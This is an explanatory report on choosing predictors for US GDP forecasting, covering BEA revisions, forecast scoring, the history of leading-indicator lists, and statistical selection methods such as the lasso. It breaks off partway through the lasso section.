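# Choosing leading indicators for GDP forecasting: small predictor sets versus large macroeconomic panels

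## The forecasting problem and why the number of predictors matters

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Central banks, finance ministries and firms base decisions on how fast it grows, and they usually need an estimate before the official figure is available. Forecasters can draw on hundreds of monthly series from statistical agencies, business surveys and financial markets, on subjects such as orders, jobs, prices and credit. But the standard American datasets begin in 1959, so there are only about 270 quarters from which to learn how any series relates to GDP, and forecasters in many other countries have fewer. Some forecasters therefore use a short list of leading indicators, which are series that tend to turn or move before total output does. Others use every series they can get and compress them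 with statistical methods. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, trace systematic work with large datasets to the late 1990s, and economists still disagree about how much the extra series add.

### The target

Forecasters normally aim at real GDP growth, which leaves out price changes. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) quotes it at an annual rate, the growth a full year would bring if the quarter's pace held. *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components* (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf, 2024) describes the timetable for estimates and revisions. BEA publishes an advance estimate about one month after the quarter ends, a second estimate a month later and a third a month after that. Each September it revises the figures for several past years, and about every five years it carries out a comprehensive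 revision that can change definitions as well as data. After a lapse in federal funding in autumn 2025, BEA did not publish its initial third-quarter estimate until 23 December, twelve weeks after the quarter ended.

The advance estimate rests partly on projections for data that have not yet come in, so later estimates differ from it. Fixler and colleagues found that over 1999–2022, estimates of real growth changed on average by 0.45 percentage points (up or down) between the advance and second estimates, by 0.58 between the advance and third, and by 1.21 between the advance and the latest available. The upward and downward revisions cancelled out almost exactly. For growth in GDP before adjusting for prices, the advance estimate had the same sign as the latest one 97 percent of the time. But an average revision of 1.21 points is large compared with growth in a fairly ordinary quarter, such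 as the 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

BEA's recent revisions to GDP growth have been larger than usual. On 25 November 2026, it raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, twice the average change for that stage (*GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). In June, it had raised its estimate of first-quarter growth by half a point, to 2.1 percent (*GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income*, 2026). That quarter was due for another revision in September, along with every other quarter back to the start of 2021 (*Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts*, 2026).

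Because the official figure comes so late, economists distinguish forecasting from nowcasting. A forecast is for a quarter that has not begun, while a nowcast is an estimate for the current quarter, or one just ended, made before the official figure appears. On the same day in November, Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, reported the new third-quarter figure alongside GDPNow, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's running nowcast, which stood at 2.9 percent for the fourth quarter. That quarter had five weeks left, and its first official estimate was about two months away. A nowcaster can use monthly figures from within the quarter, which a forecaster looking a year ahead cannot, but has to work with series that come out on different days and at different frequencies, and that statistical agencies later revise.

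### Indicators and panels

Economists sort indicators by their timing relative to total output. Building permits and new orders lead output because builders take out permits before starting work and manufacturers usually book orders before making the goods. Coincident indicators, such as industrial production and personal income, move at about the same time as output. Lagging indicators follow it. The unemployment rate, for example, often keeps rising for a while after a recovery has begun. Leading indicators are the natural choice for a forecast. For a nowcast, a coincident indicator may serve just as well, because the monthly figure only has to come out before GDP does.

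In this report, a small set of predictors has up to about 15 series, a medium set about 15 to 50, and a large set more than 50, usually 100 or more. These labels match common usage. For example, *Finite sample performance of small versus large scale dynamic factor models* (Alvarez, Camacho and Pérez-Quirós, 2012) cites a comparison of small, medium and large sets with 14, 46 and 101 series. These counts exclude lags, although each lag included in a regression adds another coefficient to estimate.

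A panel is a collection of many series observed over the same dates. The best-known American panels descend from the work of the economists James Stock and Mark Watson, whose data collection is described in *FRED-MD* (McCracken and Ng, 2015). Stock and Watson began in 1996 with 76 monthly series. They wanted to include the main monthly aggregates and coincident indicators, the important leading indicators, and a broad range of variables that behave differently over time. They also wanted each series to have a consistent definition, or one that a simple splice could repair. They later gathered 215 series and based their statistical work on the 149 with complete histories. Researchers have often tested methods on a version with 147 series. Boivin and Ng (2003) use it in *Are More Data Always Better for Factor Analysis?*, as do Alvarez and colleagues, who group its series into 13 categories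 such as real output, prices and employment.

Keeping such a panel up to date takes work. Agencies drop series and change industry classifications, and a newspaper help-wanted index becomes less informative once employers advertise online. As McCracken and Ng point out, two researchers who start from the same raw data can end up analysing different datasets. To address this, they created FRED-MD, a free monthly database that staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis maintain. It began with 134 series, 19 of which needed splicing or other adjustment. It had 128 by the time McCracken and Ng's *FRED-QD* (2021) introduced a quarterly counterpart. Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2019), in *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, call FRED-MD the most popular panel of its kind.

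Even a forecaster who uses "all the data" is using series that someone selected. Boivin and Ng point out that nobody samples a large panel to represent the economy the way a statistician samples households, and that every rule for assembling one is to some degree ad hoc.

The panels are also mostly monthly, while GDP is quarterly. When FRED-MD appeared, it held 675 months of data, which amounts to only 225 quarters of GDP. This is one reason to test methods on a monthly target such as industrial production or unemployment, as many of the best-known studies do. Results for industrial production are indirect evidence about GDP, because factories make up only part of the economy and a monthly target gives the forecaster three times as many observations.

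### Scoring a forecast

A model can fit past data closely and still forecast badly. With enough coefficients, it will fit chance patterns in the sample that don't recur. Chi and colleagues note that even simple linear models do this when the number of predictors approaches the number of observations. Forecasters therefore rely on out-of-sample tests, in which each forecast uses only observations dated before the period being forecast. For example, a researcher might estimate a model on data through the end of 1984, forecast the next quarter, and record the error, then add that quarter to the data, re-estimate the model, and repeat up to the present. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues ran such a test over almost 40 years of monthly forecasts, for five variables at five horizons.

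The usual summary of the misses is the mean squared forecast error (MSFE). If y is actual growth, ŷ is the forecast and the test covers P periods, then

MSFE = (1/P) × the sum of (y − ŷ)² over the P periods.

Mean squared forecast error (MSFE) gives large misses heavy weight because it squares each error. A forecaster who is wrong by one point in each of four quarters has an MSFE of 1. Another who is exactly right in three quarters and wrong by four points in the fourth has an MSFE of 4, although both miss by an average of one point.

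An MSFE means little alone, because some periods are much harder to forecast than others. Researchers usually divide it by the MSFE of a simple benchmark, most often an autoregressive forecast, which uses only the target's own past values:

ŷ(t+1) = a + c₁y(t) + c₂y(t−1) + … + cₚy(t−p+1).

A relative MSFE of 0.90 means that the forecast's squared errors are on average 10 percent smaller than the benchmark's, so its typical error is about 5 percent smaller. A value above 1 means that the forecaster would have done better to ignore the indicators and extrapolate from past growth.

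Most out-of-sample tests cut the data off at the right date but take the figures from today's database, after years of revision. The forecasts therefore benefit from information that was not available at the time. A stricter test uses real-time data, the figures as they stood on the day of the forecast. Chi and colleagues, who forecast the unemployment rate one month ahead, take care to keep later observations out of the estimation, but state that they set aside revisions and staggered release dates. Real-time tests are limited by how far back archives of old data go. The St. Louis Fed's *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* page offers monthly vintages from August 1999 and quarterly ones from May 2018.

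The researcher must also decide which GDP estimate to measure forecasts against. A forecast of 3.5 percent for the third quarter of 2026 missed the advance estimate by 0.1 percentage points and the second estimate by 0.8, so its squared error rose from 0.01 to 0.64 within a month. Revisions can also change how indicators rank.

### The cost of an extra predictor

Suppose that GDP growth equals a weighted sum of k predictors plus noise with variance σ², and that a forecaster has T quarters from which to estimate the weights. The textbook method is least squares, which picks the weights that minimise the squared misses over the past. The forecast for the next quarter will then go wrong for two reasons. One is the new quarter's noise, which no method can remove. The other is that noise in the past data has pushed every estimated weight somewhat off its true value, and the forecast multiplies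 each of those errors by the current value of its predictor. If the predictors follow a normal distribution and the quarters are independent of one another, the two parts add up to

expected MSFE = σ² × (1 + k/(T − k − 1)).

The numerator is the number of weights, each of which is a separate source of error. The denominator is roughly the number of quarters minus the k used up in estimation. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) prove a more general version in *Two models of double descent for weak features* and credit the case of k below T to Breiman and Freedman (1983).

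With T = 100, or 25 years of data, the multiplier on the noise is about 1.05 for 5 predictors, 1.25 for 20 and 2.02 for 50. So 50 predictors double the expected squared error even when the model is right and every predictor belongs in it. With 90 predictors the multiplier reaches 11, and with 99 the expected error is infinite. Once k exceeds T, least squares no longer has a single answer, because infinitely many sets of weights fit the past perfectly. Even with the full American record of 270 quarters, the multiplier for the 147 series of the Stock and Watson panel is about 2.2. Adding one lag of each series brings the number of weights to 294, more than the number of quarters.

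Correlation among the predictors does not change the formula's multiplier, but quarters are not independent draws, and 100 of them usually hold less information than 100 independent observations would. Estimation error is therefore likely to be larger than the formula implies.

Leaving predictors out has a cost as well. When the forecaster uses only k predictors from a larger pool, the theorem of Belkin and colleagues gives, for k up to T − 2,

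expected MSFE = (σ² + omitted signal) × (1 + k/(T − k − 1)),

where the omitted signal is the variance in GDP growth that the missing predictors would have explained. For uncorrelated predictors of equal variance, it is proportional to the sum of their squared weights. Whatever the forecaster leaves out behaves like extra noise, and the multiplier then applies to that too.

Which cost is larger depends on where the signal lies. Take a pool of 50 uncorrelated predictors, 100 quarters, a noise variance of 1 and a total signal of 2. In one imaginary economy five predictors carry the entire signal, and the forecaster knows which five. In the other, all fifty carry equal shares. The formula gives these expected errors:

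| Predictors used | Signal in five known predictors | Signal spread evenly over fifty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.05 | 2.95 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 2.76 |
| 50 | 2.02 | 2.02 |

A short list works much better in the first economy and much worse in the second. If the evenly spread signal is only as large as the noise, the number of predictors hardly matters. The expected error is about 2.0 with five, twenty or fifty predictors, because the error each added predictor introduces almost exactly offsets the error it removes.

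The same formula implies that another predictor lowers the expected error only if it explains more than 1/(T − k − 1) of the variance that the current set leaves unexplained. For T = 100, that is about 1.1 percent when the set already has five predictors and 2.0 percent when it has fifty. Economic series nearly always overlap, and only the information that the other predictors lack counts towards this threshold, so an eleventh measure of manufacturing output may well fall short.

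The left-hand column also applies only if the forecaster knows which five series matter. Someone who drew five at random from the fifty would average 2.95 in the first economy as well, so the case for a short list depends on being able to choose the right series. Belkin and colleagues draw a similar contrast with 100 candidate predictors and 40 observations. If the forecaster knows how important each predictor truly is and adds the most important first, the best set has no more predictors than there are observations. If the order is random and the signal is strong, the error is lowest with all 100 included, provided that the forecaster chooses the smallest weights among the many sets that fit the past perfectly. The steep rise in error near k = T therefore comes from plain least squares, and other ways of estimating the weights can avoid it.

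Forecasters generally take one of three approaches. Some choose a short list of predictors by judgement, using economic reasoning and long experience of which series move first. Others also want a short list but doubt that anyone can pick it well by hand, so they use a statistical rule to select it from a large pool. The rest keep the whole panel and control estimation error by condensing the series into a few common factors or shrinking their weights towards zero.

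## The case for a short list chosen by judgement

The oldest way to choose indicators is by judgement. In late 1937, with the American economy contracting sharply, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau wanted to know which statistics would signal a recovery. Wesley Mitchell, Arthur Burns and their colleagues at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the private institute that dates American recessions, drew up a list in six weeks (Stock and Watson, 1989, *New Indexes of Coincident and Leading Economic Indicators*). Most of the short lists in use today derive from that list.

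### From the 1938 list to Stock and Watson

Mitchell and Burns (1938), in *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals*, examined 487 monthly and quarterly series. The government did not yet publish GDP, so their target was the month around which upturns in production, employment, prices, profits and so on had clustered in each past recovery. They recorded how many months before or after that date each series had turned up. They kept 71 fairly consistent series, mostly by requiring a series to lead, lag or stay within three months of the date in at least two-thirds of recoveries. From these they picked the 21 they considered most trustworthy and noted the merits and defects of each.

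They also described an ideal indicator. It would cover at least half a century, lead every recovery by the same interval (preferably six months), move smoothly, have swings large enough to recognise, and be so closely tied to general business that its past behaviour was a fair guide to its future. They found no series that met all five conditions. The longest leads, in particular, tended to be the least regular:

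| Series | Average timing | Range | Business cycles covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liabilities of failed businesses (inverted) | 9 months before | 17 before to 6 after | 12 |
| Dow Jones industrial share prices | 7 months before | 18 before to same month | 10 |
| Passenger car production | 6 months before | 14 before to 1 before | 5 |
| Residential building contracts | 4 months before | 9 before to same month | 4 |
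| Factory employment | Same month | 2 before to 1 after | 5 |

Mitchell and Burns thought it unsafe to rely on a handful of series because any one could mislead. Their list of 21 would count as a medium set in this report. They also denied that the list was a "forecasting" machine and expected its users to exercise judgement.

The NBER reviewed the list in 1950, 1960, 1966 and 1975, and Moore (1983, *The Forty-second Anniversary of the Leading Indicators*) found that some of the 1938 indicators had survived every review. For the 1966 review, Moore and Shiskin (1967, *An Explicit Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators*) scored each candidate on economic significance, statistical adequacy, conformity to past cycles, timing, smoothness and currency (how soon the figures come out). The resulting list, in *Indicators of Business Expansions and Contractions*, gives 88 indicators with a score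 on each criterion. The scores ran from 0 to 100, but Zarnowitz (1992, *Composite Indexes of Leading, Coincident, and Lagging Indicators*) described the one for economic significance as subjective. Scoring let outsiders see where the reviewers had used judgement and challenge it.

Stock and Watson took up the problem again with modern statistical methods. They set out to forecast growth over the next six months in an index of current activity that they had built. They began with about 280 series, tested how well each one predicted the Commerce Department's existing index of current activity, and kept about 55. Those 55 series can form more than 200 million lists of seven, too many to try, so they added one series at a time, always choosing the one that most improved the fit. They repeated this from different starting points to see which series kept coming up.

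Judgement still played a large part in the selection. Stock and Watson kept several series that had tested badly, either because economic theory suggested they should predict activity or because they were already in the official leading index. They also dropped variables that fitted particular historical episodes in ways that made no economic sense. The final seven were building permits, unfilled orders for durable goods, the dollar's exchange rate, the number of people working part-time because of slack demand, the ten-year Treasury yield, and two gaps between interest rates.

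### Two lists in use today

The Commerce Department handed its index over in 1996 to the Conference Board, a business research organisation, by the Conference Board's own account (2009). The Leading Economic Index is now the best-known American short list. Its purpose is to signal peaks and troughs in the business cycle, which is a different job from forecasting GDP growth in a given quarter. The Conference Board (2026) gave these components and weights in March 2026:

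| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Average weekly hours in manufacturing | 0.2464 |
| New orders index of the Institute for Supply Management (ISM), from a survey of purchasing managers | 0.1657 |
| Consumer expectations for business conditions | 0.1557 |
| Ten-year Treasury yield minus the federal funds rate | 0.1200 |
| Leading Credit Index, a composite of financial indicators | 0.1012 |
| Manufacturers' new orders, consumer goods and materials | 0.0777 |
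| Manufacturers' new orders, nondefense capital goods excluding aircraft | 0.0472 |
| S&P 500 share prices | 0.0418 |
| Building permits for new private housing | 0.0301 |
| Initial claims for unemployment insurance (inverted) | 0.0142 |

The Conference Board sets the index's weights by volatility, not importance. More volatile components get smaller weights, so that in a typical month each component contributes about equally to the index's movement. A one percent rise in factory hours therefore raises the index about as much as a 17 percent fall in unemployment claims.

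The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compiles a separate index for each country from that country's own series. The indexes are designed to predict movements in GDP around its long-run trend. According to *OECD System of Composite Leading Indicators* (Gyomai and Guidetti, 2012), the OECD used industrial production as a monthly stand-in for GDP until March 2012, then switched to monthly estimates derived from quarterly GDP. It looks for an average lead of six to nine months, puts the components on a common scale and weights them equally.

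### The criteria

Compilers differ in their wording, but eight requirements recur.

A long, unbroken history matters because recessions are rare. A monthly series that starts in 2001 now has about 300 observations but covers only three recessions. Mitchell and Burns included inner tube production in their list even though its record covered only three cycles, and they noted how short that was. Breaks in a series are also a problem, because a change of definition can look like a change in the economy.

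The OECD prefers monthly series to quarterly ones, whose first figures come out only after the quarter ends. If a quarterly series is still worth including, it interpolates monthly values.

Frequent data are of little use to a forecaster unless they are published promptly. *Tracking the economy at high frequency* (Bajaña-Villagómez, García-Albán and colleagues, 2025) presents a weekly index of current economic activity in Ecuador, where official GDP appears on average 105 days after the quarter ends. Figures on newly registered firms are available after 7 days, and vehicle sales after 15. Ecuador also records imports and exports weekly or even daily, but publishes them only monthly, with a delay of about 45 days, so the weekly records do not give forecasters information any sooner.

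The fourth requirement is that revisions to an indicator be small. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve's annual revision lowered the growth of industrial production since January 2025 by about 1.4 percentage points, according to Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026). A model that used the original figures would have started with production growth that was too high. Share prices and interest rates are never revised, which is one reason they appear on nearly every list.

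The OECD judges how well a series has led the cycle by comparing its peaks and troughs with those of GDP. It looks at how much the lead varies and at both the mean and median lead, since one unusual episode can distort the mean. It also checks whether the series missed turning points or signalled ones that never happened, so a series with many false alarms does badly even if its average lead is long.

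The OECD requires a leading indicator to have both a good record and an economic reason for its lead. It recognises four kinds of reason. Some series, such as orders and construction approvals, measure an early stage of production. Others respond quickly when conditions change, as hours worked do because a firm can cut overtime before it cuts staff. Share prices and confidence surveys reflect expectations. Finally, "prime movers" such as the money supply and the terms of trade push activity up or down themselves.

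Mitchell and Burns guarded against the failings of individual series mainly by covering different parts of the economy. They valued a short list only if it could be kept short without losing too much variety. The OECD tries to take components from each of its four groups, and within each group it prefers broad series to narrow ones.

The last requirement, to avoid near-duplicates, follows from the same aim. Mitchell and Burns found several employment and payroll series almost as reliable as total factory employment, but grouped them in one entry instead of listing each separately. In Ecuador, Bajaña-Villagómez and colleagues could have split most of their monthly series into finer detail, but used only the headline figures, reasoning that closely related series share movements unrelated to the wider economy.

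### Where the criteria conflict

A series that does well on some of these criteria usually does badly on others. The most familiar trade-off is between prompt surveys and slower output data. The ISM asks purchasing managers whether their new orders rose or fell, and normally publishes the results on the first business day of the next month. But the index depends on how many firms reported a rise, so a firm whose orders grew by 1 percent counts as much as one whose orders grew by 20 percent. Industrial production measures quantities, but it comes out about two weeks later and is revised for years afterwards.

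How much those two weeks matter depends on the forecast. For a nowcast made early in the month, the survey may be the only evidence on the month just ended. For a forecast of growth a year ahead, a two-week delay hardly matters and accuracy should count for more, so no single list can be best for both. The Conference Board includes both early indicators and more accurate ones, and estimates any component not yet published from its own past values.

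A long history can also conflict with relevance, because a rule that requires fifty years of data excludes any industry younger than that. In 1938 Mitchell and Burns had fifteen cycles of data on pig iron and nine on steel ingots, but steel's trend represented the industry better, and they listed both. They had to leave out railroad purchases, which had once led recoveries strongly, because the lead had disappeared. They observed that someone compiling the list thirty or forty years earlier would have wanted railroad purchases and could not have included car production.

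### An illustration with twenty American series

The following selection is an illustration and not a published list. Suppose that a forecaster wants to predict US GDP growth over the next two quarters and starts with twenty well-known series. The series must go back to January 1978 or earlier, which takes in the run-up to the last six recessions, though one simple splice is allowed. They must be at least monthly and normally appear within five weeks of the end of the month. The remaining criteria have no natural cut-off and call for judgement. Applied in order, the eight criteria remove ten series:

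| Series removed | Criterion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Job openings | History | Starts in December 2000 |
| Corporate profits | Frequency | Quarterly |
| Business inventories | Promptness | Takes about six weeks |
| New home sales | Revisions | Small sample, large revisions |
| Industrial production | Revisions | Large annual revisions; it also moves with output, not ahead of it |
| Unemployment rate | Record of leading | Often keeps rising after a recovery begins |
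| Money supply (M2) | Record of leading | Grew quickly during the recessions of 2001, 2008 and 2020 |
| Oil price | Economic reason | Direction of the effect is no longer clear |
| Philadelphia Fed manufacturing survey | Coverage | One region, one sector |
| Housing starts | Near-duplicates | Closely follow building permits |

The oil price is the most debatable of these. It is available promptly, is never revised, and rose before most post-war American recessions. The explanation was that higher prices sent money from American households and firms abroad while the United States was a large net importer. The country now exports more petroleum than it imports, so a price rise hurts drivers but also raises drilling and export income. A forecaster who gives most weight to the historical record would keep it.

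These ten remain:

| Series kept | Start | Reason for the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Average weekly hours in manufacturing | 1939 | Employers change hours before they hire or fire |
| Initial unemployment claims | 1967 | Layoffs pick up before total employment falls |
| ISM new orders index | 1948 | Orders come before production |
| Nondefense capital goods orders | 1968, with a splice | Firms order equipment before anyone builds it |
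| Building permits | 1960 | Builders need them before starting work |
| Light vehicle sales | 1976 | Households can put off buying a car |
| S&P 500 | 1957 | Share prices reflect expected profits |
| Ten-year Treasury yield minus federal funds rate | 1954 | Falls when monetary policy tightens |
| Baa corporate bond yield minus ten-year Treasury yield | 1953 | Lenders charge more when they expect defaults |
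| University of Michigan consumer expectations | 1978, monthly | Households plan spending around expected income |

They cover the labour market, business investment, housing, consumers and finance. But this coverage depends partly on the choice of cut-offs. The Michigan survey became monthly in January 1978, just in time to meet the cut-off. Moving the cut-off to 1970 would remove both that survey and vehicle sales, the only two series about consumers' mood and spending. Forecasters would then have to relax the rule or accept a gap in coverage. Most would relax the rule, so the criteria guide the choice without determining it.

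The result is close to the Conference Board's list. That is no independent evidence for either, because the criteria come from the same tradition.

### From a list to a forecast

There are three common ways of turning ten series into one number. The simplest is a composite index with fixed weights. For the Leading Economic Index, the monthly change is

change in index = w₁Δx₁ + w₂Δx₂ + … + w₁₀Δx₁₀ + trend adjustment,

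where Δx is the change in a component and w its weight. The trend adjustment is a constant, currently −0.0858. If factory hours rise by 0.5 percent, building permits fall by 5 percent and nothing else moves, the components contribute 0.123 − 0.151 = −0.028. With the trend adjustment, the index falls by about 0.1 percent.

A change in the index is not yet a forecast of GDP. To get one, a forecaster can regress past GDP growth on earlier changes in the index:

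GDP growth over the next two quarters = a + b × (change in index over the past six months).

Only b and the constant have to be estimated, because the compilers fixed the weights without looking at how well each component predicts GDP.

A small regression gives every indicator its own coefficient instead of combining the indicators into an index. A series that predicts GDP well can then count for more, but the estimation error rises. By the formula in the previous section, with 100 quarters of data, one predictor multiplies the expected squared error by 1.01, ten predictors by 1.11, and ten predictors with three lags each by 1.43. The separate coefficients are worth estimating only if they improve the forecast by more than this increase in error.

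Estimating the weights may not improve a leading index. In *The Index of Leading Indicators*, Auerbach examined the official index when it had twelve components, using targets that included unemployment and industrial production. An equally weighted index was indistinguishable from the official one, and the official one did better than an index with econometrically estimated weights. The result does not concern GDP directly, but it is what we would expect from the formula when the weights on twelve overlapping series are estimated from only a few cycles of data.

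Stock and Watson's approach was a single-factor model. It treats the state of the economy as an unobserved series, c, that several observed series share:

Δxᵢ(t) = μᵢ + γᵢΔc(t) + uᵢ(t).

Here μᵢ is the average growth of series i, γᵢ measures how strongly the series responds to the common factor, and uᵢ is its idiosyncratic component, which captures events such as a strike in one industry. The model assumes that the idiosyncratic components are unrelated to one another, so any movement the series share must come from c. Stock and Watson estimated c from four series: industrial production, personal income excluding government transfers, manufacturing and trade sales, and hours worked. For hours they had to add past values of the factor, because employment responds slightly late. They then forecast the growth of c over the next six months from its own past and their seven leading indicators.

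The forecasts accounted for 63 percent of the variance in the six-month growth of c. The growth of c had a correlation of 0.86 with growth in real gross national product, a measure similar to GDP. Both figures come from the data Stock and Watson used to build the model, so neither is the result of an out-of-sample test.

### What forecasters gain from a short list

A short list of indicators leaves fewer weights to estimate, and a composite index leaves the fewest. This helps most where GDP data cover only a short period.

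Short lists are also easy to interpret. In January 2026 the Leading Economic Index fell for the sixth month in a row, and the Conference Board expected headwinds for the economy. But the same release showed that consumer expectations and building permits had pulled the index down most that month, and that seven of the ten components had risen over the previous six months. A reader could see that the weakness had become narrow and discount the warning. That would have been right, because GDP grew at an annual rate of about 2 percent in each of the first two quarters of 2026 and more than 4 percent in the third.

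A short list also lets an analyst investigate why each figure moved. Mitchell and Burns described a sharp rise in American building permits in the spring of 1929. It came entirely from New York City, where builders were hurrying to file plans before a new law limited the height of apartment houses. Outside New York, permits had fallen considerably. An analyst who knows ten series well is more likely to notice this than one who maintains 130. However, the mistake may matter less in the larger panel, where permits carry little weight.

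A short list takes less work to maintain than a panel. The Conference Board's database held more than 250 series besides the composite indexes, according to its *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook*, but a forecaster who uses the Leading Economic Index has only ten to follow. With so few series, though, each one matters more. Three of the ten come from the Census Bureau, and in March 2026 the Conference Board could not give dates for its next two releases because it was waiting for Census data. The OECD publishes an index for a given month only if at least 60 percent of the components are available.

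In countries with little data, a short list may be the only choice. Bajaña-Villagómez and colleagues found 17 usable series for Ecuador, slightly more than a small set. Their GDP data begin in 2004, monthly employment in 2015 and two surveys of bank credit in 2019. They included oil production because oil revenue drives much of the variation in the country's output. They left out consumer prices, partly because Ecuador uses the US dollar and has no conventional monetary policy. A statistical rule would have had little data on which to base either choice.

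### Fame and luck

A sceptic can say that indicators stay on these lists because they are famous, or got there by luck, and Stock and Watson's procedure gives some support to both objections. They kept some weak series partly because those were already in the official index. When they ran the same procedure on fifty series of random numbers, it still found seven that seemed to improve the fit.

Defenders reply that requiring an economic reason for each series leaves far fewer candidates that could fit the data by chance. That is true when the reason is specific. For example, anyone could have predicted that building permits lead construction without looking at the data. But the OECD's four groups are broad, and an economist who finds a series that looks good on a chart can usually fit it into one of them afterwards. Economic reasons can also become outdated. Mitchell and Burns ended their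 comparison of interest rates with business recoveries at 1927 because money markets had changed so much since then that the earlier record seemed a poor guide.

Rules on coverage also limit the damage from luck. If two of ten components were included by chance, the other eight still carry information, and those two are unlikely to go wrong in the same month. The rules don't help when good indicators mislead together, as they can when an upturn is real but doesn't last. In the autumn of 1932, a large share of Mitchell and Burns's most trustworthy series turned up, then fell again in the winter with the rest of the economy.

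The best evidence that the choices were not just lucky is that some have lasted. Factory hours, share prices and residential construction were among the 21 series of 1938. All three, in slightly different form, were in the official index of 1988 and are in the Conference Board's index now. Nobody in 1938 could have fitted the list to the recessions that followed. It is harder to rule out that these series may have lasted because they were already well known, since each generation of compilers started from the previous one's list.

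Stock and Watson chose seven series from a wider pool, and only one of them, building permits, was among the eleven in the official index of December 1988. Two careful selections from the same economy, made within a few years of each other, were almost entirely different. One of them may have been worse. But if many series carry much the same information about the cycle, both lists could have worked, and the choice of series matters less than their compilers supposed.

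## The case for letting a statistical rule choose the list

Stock and Watson used a statistical rule for part of their selection but sometimes overruled it on economic grounds. Other forecasters choose a rule in advance, apply it to past data for a large pool of series, and use whatever series it selects. Economists call this pre-selection because forecasters narrow the pool before estimating the forecasting model.

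### Why a rule might do better

People who chose indicators by judgement mostly studied turning points. A series can signal recessions well and still be little help in forecasting growth in ordinary quarters, which are the majority. A statistical rule can score each series on how well it has predicted GDP growth at the horizon being forecast. A forecaster who needs both a nowcast and a year-ahead forecast can run the rule once for each horizon and get two lists.

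A rule can also search more widely. Mitchell and Burns examined 487 series by hand, while Jokubaitis, Celov and Leipus searched up to 2,400 in *Sparse structures with LASSO through Principal Components*. For American investment, their method often selected building permits, which anyone choosing by hand would have suggested. But it also repeatedly selected building completions, the output of construction supplies, and detailed employment figures, none of which is on the lists in the previous section.

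The third advantage is that a forecaster can repeat the search whenever new data arrive. Jokubaitis and colleagues did so every quarter, so a series that stopped being useful could drop out without waiting for a committee to review the list. A rule can also be tested more fairly, because a researcher can run it on data ending in 2004 and see which series it would have chosen then. A committee asked to repeat that choice today would already know about the 2008 recession.

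A statistical rule can choose indicators that look useful only by chance, as Stock and Watson's test on random numbers showed, and this is much more likely with a pool of 2,400 candidates. The methods below differ mainly in how they guard against it.

### Ranking the series one at a time

The simplest rule is hard thresholding. For each candidate x, the forecaster runs a separate regression:

GDP growth(t) = a + c₁ × growth(t−1) + … + b × x(t−p) + error.

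The equation includes past growth because a series that only repeats the information in past growth adds nothing to an autoregressive forecast. The forecaster then divides b by its standard error to get a t-statistic, and keeps the series if the t-statistic is far enough from zero. A cut-off of about 2 in absolute value corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level.

Kitlinski and an de Meulen (2015), in *The Role of Targeted Predictors for Nowcasting GDP with Bridge Models*, applied this to 132 indicators for the euro area, using 24 quarters of data from 1999 to 2004. Four series passed at the 1 percent level, 20 at 5 percent and 24 at 10 percent. Even if none of the 132 were related to GDP, we would expect about 1, 7 and 13 to pass at those levels by chance. So perhaps a third of the 20 passed by chance, and the share may be higher because the procedure also chose the best of seven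 possible lags for each series.

Hard thresholding ignores overlap between series, so if one survey of manufacturers passes, five similar surveys will probably pass too. Forward selection deals with this by adding one series at a time, much as Stock and Watson did. Each new series is the one most closely correlated with whatever the earlier ones left unexplained. This ranks the series, and the forecaster takes the top 10 or 30.

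### Starting with everything and eliminating

General-to-specific elimination works in the opposite direction, starting with all the candidates in one regression. The forecaster removes the series with the smallest t-statistic, re-estimates, and repeats until every remaining series passes the threshold. After each removal, the forecaster checks whether the errors still look like noise and puts the series back if they don't.

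A statistical rule that considers the series together can find predictors that work only in combination. Suppose that neither the long-term nor the short-term interest rate predicts growth well alone, but the gap between them does. Ranking the series one at a time could reject both. A regression that includes both from the start can give one a positive weight and the other a negative weight, which amounts to using the gap.

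With 132 candidates and 24 quarters, the first regression has no unique solution. Practitioners therefore split the pool into blocks, eliminate candidates within each block, and combine the survivors for another round. They also need a strict threshold, because with 130 useless candidates, a 5 percent test lets through between six and seven on average, and a 1 percent test about one. Even the useful series that survive tend to have exaggerated weights, because a series is more likely to pass when chance has made its effect look large.

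### The lasso

The lasso, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, selects the series and estimates their weights in one step. It finds the weights that minimise

(1/T) × the sum of (y − b₁x₁ − … − bₖxₖ)² + λ × (|b₁| + … + |bₖ|).

The first part is the average squared error over the past T quarters, as in least squares. The second is a penalty, scaled by λ, on the sum of the weights' absolute values. The forecaster first puts all the series on a common scale, since otherwise the penalty would depend on their units. If λ is zero, the result is least squares. If λ is large enough, every weight is zero, and as λ falls, series enter the model. Forecasters usually set λ by cross-validation. They hold back some of the past data, fit the model to the rest with different values of λ, and choose the value whose model best predicts the data held back.

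Take two uncorrelated predictors, new orders and share prices, each scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose that a regression of GDP growth on new orders alone gives a slope of 0.8, and one on share prices alone gives 0.2. Let λ be 0.6. For a predictor with slope c, a positive weight b lowers the average squared miss by 2cb − b² and adds 0.6b to the penalty. The best choice is therefore

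b = c − 0.3 if c is above 0.3, and b = 0 otherwise.

New orders get a weight of 0.5. Share prices get exactly zero.

Share prices get a weight of exactly zero because any other weight, however small, would raise the penalty by more than it lowers the average squared miss. A weight of 0.1 would lower the miss by 0.03 but raise the penalty by 0.06, and a weight of 0.01 would lower the miss by 0.0039 but raise the penalty by 0.006. If the penalty were on the squares of the weights, with the same λ, new orders would again get 0.5, but share prices would get 0.125. The square of a tiny weight is negligible, so there is always some small weight that lowers the miss by more than it raises the penalty.

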